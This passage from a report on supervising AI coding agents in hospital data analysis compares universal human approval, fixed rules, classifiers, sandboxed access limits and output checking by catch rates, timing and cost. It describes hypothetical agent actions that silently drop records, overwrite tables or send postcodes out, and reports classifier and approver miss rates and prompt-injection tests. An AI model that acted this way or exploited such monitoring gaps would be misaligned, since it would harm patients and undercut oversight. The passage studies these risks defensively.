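This is a particular concern with agents, because they can easily produce ten versions of a table with slightly different exclusions. Checkers need to compare each new table with everything the project has already released, and ideally with other projects' releases from the same data. Someone who is asked only to approve a single script can't make that comparison, because the risk depends on tables that the script doesn't read or produce.

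### How ACRO and SACRO flag a table

ACRO is a free software package that tests results for disclosure risks while the researcher works. It is part of SACRO, a toolkit that also includes a viewer for the staff who check results. Researchers use nearly the same commands as before. In Python, the agent could produce the hospital's table like this, where `complete` is the table without the incomplete records:

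```python
from acro import ACRO
acro = ACRO(suppress=True)
acro.crosstab(complete.ward, complete.died)
acro.finalise()
```

The third line counts deaths and survivors by ward, as the standard pandas command would, and ACRO tests each cell. The burns ward has only two deaths, so that cell fails. ACRO gives the table the status "fail" and displays the reason. It also hides the cell, because the second line turns on suppression. The last line collects the results for the checker and prompts the researcher to justify any failed table that lacks an explanation.

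Preen and colleagues demonstrate ACRO on a table of average grant income for four types of grant in each of six years. ACRO hides seven of the 24 cells. Six have too few contributors. The seventh fails only the p% rule, so the small-cell rule alone would not have hidden it.

A person always makes the final decision. A "pass" means only that a result has met the minimum standards that staff would otherwise check by hand, so it may still be unsafe to release. If a result fails, the researcher can ask for an exception and give a reason. ACRO accepts any text as the reason (one of Preen and colleagues' examples reads "Trust me, I'm a professor!"), so the checker has to decide whether it is good enough.

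The version of ACRO that Preen and colleagues describe doesn't look for differences between tables, partly because environments often lack clear rules for this and partly because ACRO tests each result as the researcher creates it. It also tests only results made with its own commands, so it doesn't examine a table that an agent makes with the ordinary pandas command. The environment therefore has to make sure that every file goes to a checker, whether or not the agent used ACRO.

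A table can also pass ACRO's tests and be safe to release but still be wrong. In the code above, ACRO would flag the burns ward but not the 6,000 missing admissions.

There appear to be no published figures for how often ACRO misses an unsafe table, how often it flags a safe one or how much time it saves. Its automated tests run more than 99% of the package's Python code, but they check only whether the code works as its developers intended. Organisations such as Public Health Scotland and Wales's SAIL Databank, which holds health records for research, are deploying it. Green, a member of the SACRO team, reports that data services and researchers have begun trials. Some users had outdated statistical software, and ACRO didn't recognise one established command in Stata, a statistics program, so users had to split it into two steps. Such problems are common in new software, but they matter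 more with an agent, which might replace an unrecognised command with one that ACRO doesn't check.

### OpenSAFELY and DataSHIELD

Two other systems apply more of their protection before there are any results. One is OpenSAFELY, which researchers used to study the records of millions of patients in England during the COVID-19 pandemic. As Pawlak and colleagues describe it, researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data with the same structure as the real records, without working with the real records themselves. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real records in a secure environment, and the researchers receive only results that have passed a check. The code is public, so others can see what each project did.

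This arrangement could suit a cloud-based agent well, because the model would see only the dummy data and the checked results. But random data probably wouldn't show that patients without a blood-pressure reading died more often, so an agent or analyst working with it would have little reason to question dropping those rows. The model would also have to wait for another check to see the result of each correction, which is slow for an agent that works by trial and error.

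DataSHIELD lets researchers analyse data held by several institutions without seeing the records. They can use only a restricted set of commands, which run where each institution keeps its data and return only summary results. Automatic rules do the checking that a person would otherwise do.

DataSHIELD is therefore much faster to use, but its protection depends entirely on its commands and rules. Preen and colleagues note that some of these rules depart from standard practice. For example, DataSHIELD allows minimum and maximum values, which can belong to a single patient, and doesn't hide zeros. An agent could work within these commands, but it couldn't freely write its own code, much like an agent limited to predefined tools.

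### Output checking and the two designs

Output checking offers a longer-established example of the choice between universal approval and selective guardrails.

| System | What limits the code | Who decides whether a result may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional trusted research environment | The secure setting | Staff check every result |
| Trusted research environment with SACRO | The secure setting | Software flags risks, then staff decide on every result |
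| OpenSAFELY | Researchers develop code on dummy data | Researchers receive only checked results |
| DataSHIELD | Only permitted commands run | Automatic rules |

A traditional environment uses universal approval for results instead of actions, which is a better use of human attention. An agent might take 200 actions to produce three tables, but the checker makes only three decisions. A table contains much of the information the checker needs, whereas a request to run `ward_mortality.py` contains almost none. Checkers are also trained and aren't trying to finish the analysis themselves. All of this should make them more careful than an analyst clicking through approval requests, although no study described here compares the two directly.

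Human checking takes people's time, so there is pressure to automate it, as there is with coding agents. But SACRO's designers did not simply let software approve the easy cases. Preen and colleagues argue that fixed rules are almost always too strict or too loose, and that skilled staff should spend their time on difficult results. SACRO's software does the counting, and a person decides whether an exception makes sense. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, actions the classifier approves run immediately.

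Requiring a person to approve every result is practical here because there are few results and they can usually wait. Requiring approval for every command in an exploratory analysis would be much less practical. Checking results protects patients only if their data hasn't already left by another route, such as the agent's connection to its model.

### AI-written code in secure environments

Guidance for trusted research environments is starting to address AI. In October 2025, Crespi Boixader, Li and colleagues presented a practical guide to AI risks in these environments and ways to reduce them, along with a framework called RELEASE-AI. There is still little evidence on how well coding agents would work there.

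The most relevant test comes from Nixon and colleagues, who gave 20 tasks to eight models that researchers can run on their own computers. The tasks used data from Next Steps, a British study that has followed a group of people from age 14 to 32. One task was to combine answers from several rounds of the survey into a single variable for ethnicity. The models, acting as agents, wrote and ran R code in a closed local environment, and Nixon and colleagues compared the results with a dataset that experienced human researchers had prepared.

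| Model | Requested variables produced | Produced variables that were correct | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 38.3% |

The best two models need only a powerful consumer graphics card or a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't use cloud models. In late 2025, Couch and Altman wrote that models small enough for a laptop still had considerable shortcomings as agents.

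But the first two columns show how easily silent errors could enter the data. The best model produced almost every variable, so the dataset would look complete to a researcher, but about one in seven variables was wrong. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since a categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its values matched. The prompts for these results spelled out the coding logic in detail, which an analyst in a hurry might not do.

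The test measured the quality of the prepared data, not whether any of it was safe to release. It also included no leading cloud model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital gives up by keeping everything local.

Getting permission to run an agent may be just as difficult. When Preen and colleagues worked with five British environments, operators disagreed about how risky it was to allow Python at all, and an agent that writes its own Python is a bigger request.

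### Current rules for health data

Vendors' default settings don't always match what their customers' health-data agreements cover. HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health records, applies to hospitals and to companies that process patients' data for them. Such a company signs a business associate agreement that sets out its duties. According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, an organisation that turns on HIPAA support gets this agreement, but it doesn't automatically cover Claude Code. To be covered, the organisation also needs either zero data retention, which only some accounts can get, or an additional HIPAA configuration for Claude Code. Claude Code may still be available without either, so an analyst could use it with patient data without realising that the agreement doesn't apply.

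The hospital may also have to choose between a stronger model and shorter data retention. Some models, including Claude Fable 5, are available only if Anthropic keeps data for 30 days. Anthropic allows these models in Claude Code under the health-data agreement only if the organisation uses the HIPAA configuration without zero data retention.

With that configuration, Claude Code sessions start in Manual mode unless another setting selects a different one. Auto mode remains available, so a hospital that wants a person to approve every command has to disable it for the whole organisation. Even then, Manual mode lets the agent read files in the working folder without approval, so the agreement with Anthropic protects those records more than the approval requests do.

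*How to Setup and Use AI Coding Assistants in RStudio*, a help page from the University of Michigan's depression research centre, focuses on which model receives the data. It advises researchers who work with health records to avoid Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar tools, because the university hasn't approved them for such data. Researchers can instead connect Posit Assistant to GPT models through the university's own service or run a model on their own computer. The page isn't official policy, and it tells researchers to confirm the rules with the university's security staff.

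The same page is much less strict about approving actions. For analysis, it recommends reviewing a plan and then switching to a mode that edits code without requiring approval. Who may receive the data and which actions need approval are separate decisions, so a team can reasonably be strict about one and flexible about the other.

According to the page, researchers can also send data out through code suggestions without realizing it. RStudio, the program in which many researchers write R, can suggest code as they type, and this feature uses its own AI provider. In autumn 2026, researchers couldn't connect it to a model on their own computer, so someone who had set up a local model for chat could still send information elsewhere. Users can turn off both chat and code suggestions by default and enable them only for projects without sensitive data, according to *Posit AI and blocking sensitive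 data*, a thread on Posit's forum.

If something goes wrong, the hospital needs a record of what the agent did. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Claude Code can export a log of its permission decisions, mode changes and connections to other services. Each event carries an identifier for the user's request, so an auditor can trace what followed from it. After a disclosure, the log can help the hospital work out which patients to notify.

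### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Approvals given without reading the material would be weak evidence of such oversight.

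The article doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

Most ordinary data analysis falls outside Article 14 because it isn't a high-risk use. An agent that calculates a hospital's death rates by ward for an internal report would generally not be covered, although data protection law would still apply to the patients' records. If the hospital used the same data to build a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first, that system would probably count as high-risk.

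## Speed, control and coverage on the same task

### A 25% increase in pull requests

Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain how it got this figure. It may have compared the same developers before and after they switched, or those who switched with those who didn't. In the second case, some of the gap probably existed already, because developers who give agents large tasks have the most to gain from auto mode. A pull request is also only a proposal, which colleagues may reject.

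By a rough calculation, the time spent answering approval requests could explain the whole gain only for the busiest users. Producing 25% more pull requests in the same hours means spending 20% less time on each, which saves 12 minutes per hour. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a short approval request, so a developer would have to answer 44 requests an hour to lose 12 minutes. Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. The rest of the gain would have to come from agents that keep working while the user is away, or from differences between the users.

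### Seconds per check

The table shows the median time per decision for several kinds of check. The times for automatic checks come from the tests in *Shall We Approve?*, which included CARE, a program that checks shell commands against fixed rules.

| Check | Median time | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Person, short description | 16.3 s | Office work |
| Person, full log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | Office work |
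| Person, consequence statement | 33.2 s | Office work |
| Caper's approving model | 3.2 s | Programming |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.64 s | Programming |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.31 s | Programming |
| CARE | Under 0.01 s | Programming |

Caper's sandbox adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten decisions per task, Caper would add roughly 40 seconds, while a person answering short requests would add almost three minutes. Caper's approving model costs about 1.4 cents per task.

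Giving that model a report of the command's effects didn't slow it down. Its median time was 3.3 seconds without the report, and the report reduced its 95th-percentile time from 11.4 seconds to 6.4. Qwen3Guard was among the fastest checks, deciding in a third of a second, but it blocked nothing in the tasks where a tool secretly damaged a file.

Cutting the number of approval requests reduces the time spent on them by a smaller percentage. In Yan's simulated day, people who approved all 18 actions spent an average of 142.1 seconds on them. Those who had a model handle eight of the actions spent 120.0 seconds on the other ten. They had 44% fewer requests but spent only 16% less time, probably because the model had removed the easy decisions.

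These times also apply only when someone is at the screen. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent logs hosted by the University of Washington, tool calls in OpenAI's Codex took a median of 0.16 seconds longer than the commands themselves, but in 1% of calls the difference was 10.2 seconds or more. The difference includes start-up and scheduling delays as well as any wait for approval, so it is an upper limit on approval time.

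Waits are much longer when an agent needs a new message from its user. In SyFI TraceLab, the median wait was about 86 seconds, and one in ten lasted roughly 15 minutes or more. These were waits between requests rather than for approvals, but an agent that asks for permission while the analyst is away will also be idle.

Access limits don't add a wait to each action, but they can stop a task by withholding a permission it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used a synthetic company and synthetic tasks to test a model that predicts from a task description which permissions an agent needs. Limits set by department removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted risk from excess permissions. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%, but left 21 of the 100 test tasks without a permission they needed. In a working system, the agent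 would have to ask for the missing permission or give up.

A well-timed check can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a method for choosing when an agent should pause for confirmation. Its 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with these pauses than when they checked only at the end, because an early mistake found at the end could force them to start again. The pauses saved time by letting participants correct the agent's work, not by preventing harm to the computer or the data.

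None of these times comes from data analysis. No published figures appear to exist for how long an analyst takes to approve a query, how many correct analyses a team completes under each design, or how long staff take to check a table before release. The effect of these delays probably varies a lot between analyses. Half a minute hardly matters before an hour-long query, but in an exploratory session with 60 short queries, approvals would take about 16 minutes with short descriptions and 33 minutes with consequence statements.

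### The hospital example under five designs

A faster check is useful only if it still stops the harm. The table compares five designs on the hospital analyst's request for death rates by ward. The entries are judgments, because nobody appears to have tested all five on the same analysis.

The fixed rules are the hospital's example rules for SQL, shell commands and Python, and the classifier resembles Claude Code's. The access limits are a read-only account without postcodes, a sandbox without network access, and a trial run for any task that needs to write. Output checking means trained staff examine each table before it leaves the hospital.

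| Step | Universal approval | Fixed rules | Classifier | Access limits with a trial run | Output checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the table | Asks | Allow it | Allows it | Allow it without postcodes | No effect |
| 2. Drop 6,000 admissions | Unlikely to stop it | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it | May catch it |
| 3. Overwrite the source table | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it | Stop it | Too late |
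| 4. Send postcodes | May stop it | May stop it | Likely to stop it | Stop it | Too late |
| 5. Print a cell that counts two patients | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it before release |

*Step 1.* The analysis needs the table, so it is right to let the agent read it, although any records the code prints still go to the model's provider. Removing the postcodes makes this disclosure less serious, but the provider could still learn which admissions ended in death.

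*Step 2.* An analyst asked to approve running code has little reason to look for dropped rows. Output checking is more likely to catch them because staff could compare the table's 42,000 admissions with the 48,000 in the source. They would have to do this deliberately, since the table would pass a check for disclosure alone.

In step 3, a person and the fixed rules can both miss an overwrite inside a script, and the classifier doesn't check edits to files in the project folder. A read-only account blocks the overwrite however the agent attempts it.

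The trial run matters when the agent needs to write. In one test in *Shall We Approve?*, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with the command `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it. Caper's trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its approving model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

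A trial run is less dependable than withholding a permission, because a model still has to interpret the run's effects. In the tasks with hidden damage, Caper blocked the harmful command 84.3% of the time.

*Step 4.* The classifier should block transfers to outside services, but it may not recognise postcodes in a column with an unclear name. The sandbox stops the transfer whatever the column is called.

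*Step 5.* Code that counts deaths by ward looks the same whether the smallest cell contains two patients or 200. The small number doesn't exist until the code has run, so only output checking can find it. But if the agent uses an outside model, the provider has already received the cell.

No design covers all five steps. Access limits and output checking together cover steps 3 to 5, but someone still has to compare the counts to find the missing admissions.

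### What a person adds to a classifier

A hospital that already uses a classifier needs to know how many more harmful actions a human approver would stop. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and the testers refused only six that it missed, which raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

The person's added catch rate is therefore 6 ÷ 1,053, or about 0.57%. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The added catch rate is the product of two numbers:

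Added catch rate = classifier's false-negative rate × share of its misses that the person catches

In the experiment, this is 11.0% × 5.2%. Even a perfect reviewer could have added at most 11 percentage points, because the classifier missed only 116 commands.

The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of 6.

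An attentive data owner might add more than the testers did. The testers had little information beyond the command, which the classifier could also read, whereas a data owner has background knowledge about the data. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners consider whether an action fits the task and the agent's running environment, and a data owner knows more about both.

People also judge an action better when they recognise its consequences. In the group that reviewed every action in Yan's experiment, 27 of 34 people refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport. Both actions went beyond the task, but the post was more obviously risky. An analyst might react as strongly to reading in an approval request that the code would send postcodes outside the hospital.

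When shown consequence statements, the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues refused 75.8% of malicious actions. If a data owner caught the same share of the classifier's misses, the combined catch rate would rise by about 8.3 percentage points, to about 97%. That estimate is optimistic, because half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were malicious and the classifier's misses may be harder to spot than the average harmful action.

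A human reviewer can raise the catch rate more when the classifier is weaker. To raise it by 10 percentage points in Anthropic's experiment, a reviewer would have had to catch 105 or 106 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful actions it examined, so a reviewer could add 10 points by catching one in seven of those misses. Without error rates for data analysis, a hospital can't tell which case is closer to its own.

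### The break-even rule

Reviewing every action is worth its cost when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the person's added catch rate, L is the average loss from a harmful action, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and each review costs $0.50. That covers about 33 seconds for someone paid $54 an hour, which is enough time to read a consequence statement. Reviewing 10,000 actions then costs $5,000, and ten of those actions are harmful. If d is 0.10, the reviewer stops one harmful action that the classifier would have allowed, so the reviews pay off only if that action would have caused more than $5,000 in damage.

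At the testers' added catch rate of 6/1,053, the reviewer would stop about 0.06 harmful actions for the same $5,000. The loss from each harmful action would have to exceed about $88,000 to justify that cost. Given the uncertainty in the testers' rate, the threshold could be anywhere from about $40,000 to $240,000.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the frequency of harmful actions, keeping the cost of a review at $0.50.

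| Chance that an action is harmful | Loss needed if d = 0.10 | Loss needed if d = 6/1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | About $880,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | About $88,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | About $8,800 |

Each row assumes the same d, but the answer depends as much on the reviewer's attention as on how often harm occurs. Raising d from the testers' rate to 0.10 lowers the threshold by a factor of about 18.

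### Public data and patient data

Suppose that a harmful action on a public dataset costs $200, the price of a few hours spent downloading and cleaning it again. For patient records, suppose that the average loss is $1 million, including the investigation, notifying patients and legal claims. (Both losses and the probabilities are invented.)

| Data | Chance that an action is harmful | Loss prevented per review if d = 0.10 | Loss prevented per review if d = 6/1,053 |
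|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 in 1,000 | $0.02 | $0.001 |
| Public | 1 in 100 | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Patient | 1 in 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.57 |
| Patient | 1 in 1,000 | $100.00 | $5.70 |

A $0.50 review always costs more than it saves on the public data, even with an attentive reviewer and one harmful action in 100. On the patient data, it never costs more than it saves, though it barely breaks even with a reviewer like the testers and one harmful action in 10,000.

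The loss depends on everything the agent can reach, not only on the dataset the analyst has opened. If the account used for a session on public data also gives access to patient records, the session belongs in the lower half of the table. Restricting the account's access moves the session back to the upper half.

Public data may also be riskier per action, because strangers can write prompt injections into it. Recent models resist many of these attacks without a separate check. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. None worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with permission checks switched off. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so new ones might succeed more often.

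The patient rows also hold only if the approver can detect the harm from the request. For the two-patient cell in step 5, d is essentially zero because the number hasn't been calculated when the approver sees the request. Reviewing the request has virtually no chance of preventing the loss, so it isn't justified however large the loss is. The hospital should review the finished table instead.

The rule works better for particular types of action than for a whole session. If one in 20 attempts to write to a source table is harmful, the average loss is $20,000 and d is 0.10, each review would prevent an expected loss of $100. Reviewing code that only draws a chart would prevent almost nothing. A selective guardrail would require a person's approval for writing to the table but not for drawing the chart.

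### Costs and losses the rule omits

The formula treats d, the added catch rate, as constant, but attention falls as requests increase. The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5% over a session. If their added catch rate fell in proportion, the break-even loss would rise from about $70,000 to $240,000, assuming one action in 1,000 is harmful. Each unnecessary request can therefore make later reviews less effective, and the $0.50 doesn't include that effect.

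Wu and colleagues' survey of safety-critical developers suggests that a larger loss may not make people more attentive either, so a hospital shouldn't assume that d will be 0.10 just because its data are sensitive.

Supervision is also tiring, which time measurements don't show. In that survey, 83% of all developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

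Wrong refusals can cost more than the reviews themselves. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers shown consequence statements refused 14.2% of legitimate actions. If each wrong refusal takes an analyst five minutes to resolve, at $54 an hour, this adds an average of about $0.64 to each review of a legitimate action. This estimate is probably too high for everyday use, where Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests. Even if all of those refusals were mistakes, they would add about $0.14 per review.

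The loss is also hard to express in money. A patient whose diagnosis leaks may suffer harm for which the hospital never pays. If the hospital counts only its own fines and legal costs, it will review too little. It may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a rare disaster. The law or a data agreement may require a review regardless of the calculation.

Finally, the rule compares reviewing every action with relying on the classifier alone, and it leaves out other ways to spend the money. In the earlier example, $5,000 paid for 10,000 reviews and stopped one of ten harmful actions, even with d at 0.10. If most of the expected loss comes from leaked postcodes, the hospital could remove the agent's access to that column for far less, and this protection wouldn't weaken after the fiftieth request.
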